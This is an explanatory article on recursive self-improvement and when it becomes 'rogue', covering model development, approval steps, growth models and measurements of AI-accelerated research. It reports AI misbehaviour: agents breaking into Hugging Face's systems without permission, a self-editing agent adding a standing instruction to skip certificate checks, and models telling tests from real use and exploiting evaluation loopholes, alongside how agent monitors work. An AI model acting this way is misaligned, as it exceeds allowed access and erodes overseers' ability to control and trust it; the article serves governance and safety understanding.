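# Rogue recursive self-improvement: AI systems that improve themselves outside sanctioned control, and the guardrails against it

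## Background: how an AI model is made, and who approves each step

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system makes a more capable version or successor of itself, which then does the same. The loop is rogue when it runs without valid approval from the people responsible for the system, or when they can't stop it. No case of rogue RSI is publicly known, but some of its elements exist. AI systems write much of the code used to build their successors, and AI agents have sometimes acted outside what their developers allowed. Whether these elements could combine into rogue RSI depends on how a company makes a new model, who has to approve each step, and what anyone could check afterwards.

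### Weights, compute and agents

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds examples to the network, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, repeating this a very large number of times. For most practical purposes, the finished model is a large file containing these weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Researchers can read every number in the file and still not know what most of them do.

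Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to run them. A training run is any process that sets or changes a model's weights. Runs vary enormously in size, and the largest is pre-training, in which the network learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

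Post-training comes next and needs much less compute. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The reward can come from human judges or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Either way, training rewards what the developer can measure, and the model may end up pursuing aims the developer did not intend. This is called misalignment, a term that does not imply malice or consciousness.

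Some post-training needs very little data. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation transfers ability from a teacher that is already good, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. This is an important limit on RSI, because a loop that used only distillation would produce copies, and developing a more capable successor would require other methods.

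A model on its own only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when developers add software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. The scaffolding also feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next one. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours. The scaffolding and the computers it runs on also determine which files the agent may open, which machines it may start and when a human has to confirm an action. The same model can therefore run in a chat window with no ability to act, or in a company's data centre with permission to launch training runs. Better scaffolding can also make a system more capable without further training.

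### From one model to its successor

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. The sequence below is simplified, because developers repeat parts of it many times and companies publish little about their internal approvals.

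Senior researchers and executives first decide what the next model should do better and how much compute to give it, and they record these decisions in plans, budgets and meeting notes. Anthropic compares the levels of responsibility to the stages of a career. A new employee carries out a task someone else has specified, a more experienced one is given a goal and works out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says Claude now handles the first two kinds of work well but still has large gaps in the third.

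Next, an engineer, or an agent working for one, writes a change to the training software. A colleague reads it before it joins the shared codebase, and version-control software stores the change with its author, its date and the name of the person who approved it. This is probably the best record that any step leaves, although it does not show how carefully the colleague read the change. Anthropic reported that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes as well. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and estimated that it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that later caused trouble on the claude.ai website, which is enough to make it useful alongside human reviewers but too few for it to replace them.

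Teams also decide how to collect, clean and filter the training data, and they keep versions of the datasets and filters. A growing share of the data is synthetic, meaning that AI systems generated it. Whoever chooses the data shapes the next model, sometimes in ways that are not visible. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

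Researchers try their ideas on small models first, because small runs use little compute. Approval is loosest at this step. A researcher with a compute allowance can typically start an experiment without asking anyone, so the allowance is the main control. The system that allocates chips logs which account started each job. Agents multiply the number of decisions to start experiments. Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time in August, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*.

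Staff could not approve every action taken by 30,000 agents, so software does most of the monitoring. Nearly everything the agents do is recorded, but people read very little of it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, describes two monitors. The first checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. The second reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for another look, about 50 of which reach a person.

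Someone with authority over the budget has to commit the chips for the large training run. Engineers then watch the error figures, restart machines that fail and save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. Checkpoints document the run, but each is also a complete model that someone could copy or use before the run is over. People can and do stop runs. Сизов reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its training after discovering that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. The pause came too late to prevent the break-in, but someone had the authority and the means to order it.

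Next the developer tests the model for both useful and dangerous skills and writes up the results. Outside evaluators sometimes take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance before release does not reliably predict performance in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

Executives weigh the results and decide whether to release the model, in some companies with advice from a safety committee. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Companies record the release decision in an internal sign-off and usually publish a document about the model. To deploy the model, engineers connect it to products, add filters, monitor its use, and often fine-tune it further, which begins a new round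 of small approvals.

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that humans still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Most of the work on a successor happens between these formal decisions, under a budget or review rule that a person set before anyone had specified the work. When an agent does that work through an employee's account, the log can show the employee's name beside a choice the employee never saw.

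### Internal, released, closed and open models

A developer can deploy a model internally, for its own staff and agents, without releasing it to anyone else, and often does so before a release. Anthropic's charts list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once from the date employees gained access and once from its release date. A company may therefore use its strongest model to help build the next one before the public has seen it.

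Outsiders know little about this period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of internally deployed systems as particularly limited, though it acknowledges that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Still, nearly all the records described above are open only to the developer.

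Released models differ in what the developer makes available. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers, and the weights stay there. The company can watch for misuse, cut off an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A fully open-source model also comes with the training code and either the data or enough information about it for others to study the model and build something similar. Many developers release the weights without the rest, and people often call those models open-source too.

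Open weights have considerable benefits for research and business, especially for people who could never pay for pre-training. They also let anyone who downloads a strong model skip that expensive step, then fine-tune the model, build an agent around it and deploy it without the developer's approval. The developer cannot recall the file. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, and they can run it where no company is monitoring. How far they could get towards making a better model, rather than just a modified one, depends mostly on compute.

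### Where the idea came from

The argument behind RSI is older than the development and approval process described in this section. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is capable enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he wanted the machines to aim to serve human beings.

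In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people would educate a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He also recommended having a single such machine, under United Nations control, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

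The most often quoted version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The earlier steps follow from the definition, but the explosion does not, because the definition does not specify how much each generation improves on the one before. If the gains shrink fast enough, the series levels off. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, later addressed that weakness and analysed how limits on computation would affect such a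 process.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the line often leave out this condition, but Scribner includes it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave the idea its present name. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits him with popularising the term and proposing a "seed AI" that would set off the explosion. Yudkowsky meant a program designed from the start to understand and modify itself. At first it would be weak and would improve small parts of itself, as judged by simple measures its programmers supplied. Later it could work on its whole design.

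People used to picture self-improvement as a program rewriting its own source code, and neural networks seemed badly suited to that. *Recursive self-improvement*, an older reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. Good had correctly predicted in 1965 that advanced AI would use "vast artificial neural circuitry". The entry's doubt was still reasonable, because a language model does not edit its own weights directly. It can instead do the work of the people who train the next network, so the current debate is about code review, experiments and training runs.

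The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) moved from specialist forums into general news in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the change to a June publication in which Anthropic gave figures for how much of its code Claude was writing and argued that the trend pointed towards an AI that designs its own successor. OpenAI wrote that it too saw early signs of RSI, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after it. Others were less enthusiastic. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and compute, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw some marketing in Anthropic's framing, but also many sincere beliefs.

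In September Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Days earlier, several heads of AI companies had joined a call to slow the technology down. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some leading companies apply the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) to any case in which AI feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for an AI that does the work fully autonomously. RSI has not begun under the narrower definition, but under the broader one it has been going on for years, since developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

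## What recursive self-improvement is, and how much of it exists

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun often agree about what is happening inside AI companies. They disagree about how much autonomy or acceleration the term requires. Even if they settled on a definition, they would still have to measure whether AI development meets it, which is harder.

### Competing definitions

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted the usages in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use the broad sense that Fortune described, in which any feedback counts, and Anthropic uses the narrow one, which requires full autonomy. The note adds a third usage, from the researcher Nathan Lambert, which requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

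Anthropic's definition of RSI can give odd results. A company where AI does 95% of the research, and whose models are improving three times as fast as before, would not have RSI. But an AI that took ten years to build a slightly better successor without human help would qualify.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and define its parts separately. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for abilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is possible in some equations but not in any physical system. A company could automate all of its research and see no acceleration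 if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them, a possibility that Good's 1965 argument left out.

Computer scientists have focused more on the mechanism. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes two kinds of work by who controls the measure of improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better against a fixed outside measure, such as a set of software tests. In open-ended RSI, it also changes the measure or the machinery that produces the improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines RSI as a system revising the mechanism that governs its own later updates, then using the revised mechanism in the next round. Under this definition, a person may still approve each revision.

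Most of these definitions require the system to improve whatever does the improving, so a model that trains itself to write better poems doesn't count. They also require each round to build on the gains of the last, and human input to shrink by degrees as the loop closes. Chen and colleagues call a loop human-in-the-loop when a person reviews each change, and human-on-the-loop when an automatic signal picks the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. In nearly all the papers they surveyed, a human still audits the system's results.

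### Some hard cases

A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and many compilers can translate their own source code. If programmers add an optimisation and have the compiler rebuild itself, the new copy runs faster. Rebuilding it again changes nothing, and compiler engineers routinely check that the last two copies are identical. The speed improves only once because running faster doesn't enable the compiler to create new optimisations.

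The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, comes closer to RSI. It is a coding agent that edits its own scaffolding, while the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives the promising ones as starting points for later versions. On a benchmark of real software bugs, its score rose from 20% to 50%. Since the tasks consist of editing code, an agent that does better on them should also be better at editing itself, and later versions build on that gain. But the fixed weights limit how far it can improve, and the agent can't alter the selection procedure, which its developers wrote. It is RSI on a small scale, though in Chen and colleagues' terms it is still bounded self-refinement.

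A 2026 system called Hyperagents removes one of those limits by letting an agent edit its own improvement procedure. Flaws can carry over from one round to the next, just as gains do. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno gave Hyperagents programming tasks that used untrusted security certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean ones.

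Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to score them. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by about 1%. Gemini models therefore helped build their successors, but engineers did nearly everything else, and faster training doesn't by itself produce a better model. Such gains can also run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency, further work can at most double that.

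Finally, a company's executives could order a model to do all the work of training its successor, then give the successor the same order. Pu and colleagues' definition allows for this, and there is little reason to call it anything other than RSI. People can control whether the loop runs without doing any of the work in it, so a loop can be completely automatic and still sanctioned.

Salvaggio objects to the word "self" and reasonably asks what it refers to. A successor is a different file of weights, trained on data that other people wrote, by a company with thousands of employees and many chips. One could say that the company is improving itself with the help of its products. This is a good reason not to picture a single mind growing in isolation. It is a weaker objection to the argument about growth, which requires only that each model's abilities affect how soon a better one arrives.

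### When the loop speeds up

A short calculation shows what that argument depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Software in this sense has improved a great deal. The compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700 since then, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into software so far, and suppose that

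A = E^r

The exponent r measures the return on research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software level. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the level, and if r is 0.7, it raises the level by only about 62%.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do research twice as fast, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the effort arrives twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the result for several values of r, along with the time ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took six months.

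| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | a little over 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. With r at 1.2, that time is about four and a half years. This is the "explosion" in the equations, though in reality some limit would stop it first. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The value of r does not determine the initial pace, so a company that suddenly automated its research could get a large burst of progress even with r at 0.7, but the burst would then fade.

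### Estimates of r, and the bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both software and research effort triple every year, which puts r at 1, on the border. Both figures are uncertain. They list estimates of software progress that include 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole development process, which would give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1 if effort still triples. These two estimates measure different things, and data on training compute since 2024 are poor, so the spread mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows.

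Other work has not narrowed the range much. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software explosion was plausible. Davidson and Thomas Houlden published a follow-up the same year, in which they ran their model with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, relies on a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues of the returns to ordinary software research. Those returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

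The calculation above also assumed that research effort doubles whenever software does. It won't if a shortage of people or chips limits the work. If effort rises only in proportion to A^s, with s below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and the loop speeds up only if rs is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and s at 0.5, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before.

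Cunningham and colleagues roughly tested whether the loop sustains itself, which amounts to estimating s. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with AI. If they were right, each point on the index corresponded to about 9% more research productivity. In the economists' model, acceleration sustains itself only if each point adds more than about 15%. The 9% estimate corresponds to an r of 1 and an s of about 0.56 in the formula, so if staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take roughly a third longer than the last.

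The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over more than a year of very different models, and the economists think the return per point is rising. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but might become so soon.

Compute is the most obvious bottleneck. Researchers have to test their training ideas on chips, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If research needs chips and thinking in fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether research does need them in fixed proportions, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic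 and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could substitute for compute in one version of their model, but not in the version that allowed for experiments growing along with the leading models. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

There is also evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through the extreme case, in which the available compute limits how useful an algorithm can be, so a developer with a fixed number of chips eventually stops making progress. AI may also improve only some parts of training. If two processes each use half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, total compute use halves and then stops falling. The economists call such episodes growth spurts.

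More capable models bring in revenue, which buys chips, so the compute limit can rise, but only slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. In their July note, Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks, didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

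Human judgement may be the other bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If people have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, even infinitely fast AI makes the process only ten times faster. That would still be an enormous change, and Anthropic makes roughly this argument. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with big new ideas arriving years apart, so AI could speed up progress considerably without ever acquiring good research taste.

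Taste is hard to automate because it is hard to check. A test suite can show that a program runs, but not that it was worth writing. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where something reliable, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can score the result, and worst where a model judges its own work. They cite an influential finding by Jie Huang and colleagues that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse when they try.

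### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic has published more about its internal use of AI than its competitors have, and it states caveats for most of the figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%.

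In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code, not their value. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive.

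The fourfold speed-up comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they thought they would have produced without AI. People are bad at this kind of estimate. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

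A firmer comparison comes from the same task, which Anthropic gives to each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI and is asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that a leading model could be trained 52 times faster. But on this task, Claude went from somewhat below a skilled human to far above one in a year.

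Anthropic also let a team of agents work on an open question in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

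People have sometimes overstated the result of another Anthropic study, which tested Claude's judgement in research. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the humans chose badly. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude has become better at noticing a mistake in progress, but that is far from having better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

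Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR took no payment. Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

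METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for this difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

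Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models make that reading difficult. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

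A faster pace may have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet contribute much of importance to the central parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

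Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Its motive, to avoid helping competitors, is reasonable, but the public can see only one benchmark index, which is becoming saturated, and must otherwise trust METR. METR seems to have been candid about its own position. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

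Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress in AI comes from better software and more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra's final estimate is around tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report when using internal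 models.

If those gains keep compounding, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment doesn't establish that they will. METR measured Anthropic's pace while its staff and chips were still growing, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires the loop to speed up without that growth. Anthropic's pace could therefore have doubled even with r multiplied by s below 1. Still, the rise in reported gains from fourfold to twelvefold in a few months, if roughly accurate, might well change the economists' September verdict. It would clear their 15% threshold if the models had gained fewer than about seven points on the index in that time.

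### Tests of harder research

METR's time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. The horizon has recently been doubling about every four months. A longer horizon does not always mean more useful work, though. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

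On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is relevant to recursive self-improvement. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

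Results on other kinds of research are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise documents that AI companies published with recent models. In those results, AI generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solved few complex debugging problems. These benchmark problems differ from those that arise in training a real language model, so the economists also want companies to publish how autonomous systems do on real training problems.

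They also cite two studies of AI research ability. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones. In 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Both findings may be right despite the apparent conflict, because an idea can look good before anyone has tried it. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes work on "scientific amnesia", where a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. Chen and colleagues also warn that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. In a closed loop, the system would choose its next experiment based on such papers.

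## What makes self-improvement rogue

A fully automated loop can still be sanctioned, so whether it is rogue depends on its relationship to the people responsible for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". This covers agents that run in secret, but not a loop that the whole company knows about and nobody can turn off. A definition of rogue RSI has to cover both.

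### Four questions about control

For any change that an AI system makes to itself or its successor, there are four things to find out:

1. Did someone with authority approve this change?
2. Did they understand what they were approving?
3. Can they observe it?
4. Can they stop it and reverse it?

The authority needed depends on the change. A researcher with a compute allowance can approve a small experiment, but probably not the removal of a monitor, and certainly not a loop with no end date. Approval also has to come first. If an executive discovers a loop after three rounds and lets it continue, that sanctions only the later rounds. And someone has to approve the loop itself, not just its parts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a governance project, assumes that recursive self-improvement will come through many compounding improvements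 rather than one breakthrough. In that case, staff could approve every improvement without anyone deciding that the company should have a self-improving system.

Nobody knows what most of a model's weights do, so if approval required complete understanding, no company could validly approve a training run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests a more practical standard. Between them, the people responsible for a piece of research should thoroughly understand its design, how its code behaves and how the team did the work, and they should be familiar with its main findings. They don't have to explain how the model works internally any better than the rest of the field can. For a self-improving loop, this would presumably mean knowing what the system may change, what score determines which changes it keeps, and when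 the loop ends.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, uses the term "oversight loss" when supervisors, human or automated, can't reliably detect, constrain or reverse harmful behaviour. A company that logs everything but reads almost none of it can reconstruct events later, but can't observe them as they happen. Stopping a self-improvement loop requires access to the machines that run it. Reversing it also requires a clean earlier version and some idea of when the problem began.

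RSI is rogue if it lacks valid approval or if the people responsible can't stop it. Approval isn't valid if the people who gave it didn't understand what they were approving. If nobody can observe a loop, usually nobody can stop it, because people don't shut down a process they don't know about. Irreversible changes make any mistake more serious, but they aren't enough to make a loop rogue, since companies sometimes do irreversible things on purpose, such as publishing a model's weights.

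Approval and control can come apart, as the table shows.

| | People can stop it | People can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | Sanctioned: agents train a successor within limits that staff set and understand | Rogue: an approved successor has copied its weights to machines the company can't reach |
| No valid approval | Rogue: an agent starts its own training loop on company chips, and an engineer could end the job | Rogue: the same loop, running on stolen weights and rented chips |

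The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't engaged in recursive self-improvement, but they show how behaviour can be unapproved yet stoppable. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), no human knew of or approved what they did, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so someone could have shut them down. The ability to shut agents down is reassuring only if someone notices what they are doing in time.

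Control can also fail after a valid approval. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that if RSI took off, it might be hard to keep humans in the loop, even if the AI were trying to help them, because the process would move too fast or the judgements would be too complex. Executives would still be able to shut the process down, but they wouldn't know when to do so.

### The dispute over the word

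Many people dislike the term "rogue AI" because it anthropomorphizes software, which means giving it human traits such as intent or desire. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) explained the concept when the July incident made it topical. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think the agents act on their own are less likely to notice the human responsibility for building them. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks the language makes the problem of control harder. Seth also pointed out that Anthropic's agents, in a separate incident, had been following human instructions.

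Salvaggio, who also objected to the "self" in self-improvement, makes the complaint most fully in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in Cybernetic Forests. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety mechanisms, set them some tasks that no model had ever solved, and left them an indirect route to the internet. Salvaggio argues that these were all human decisions, and that they drop out of the story once the models are said to have "gone rogue". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, similarly blames poor scoring of the agents and poor detection of what they did. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) thinks the habit of describing models this way also affects how researchers build safety tests and interpret the results.

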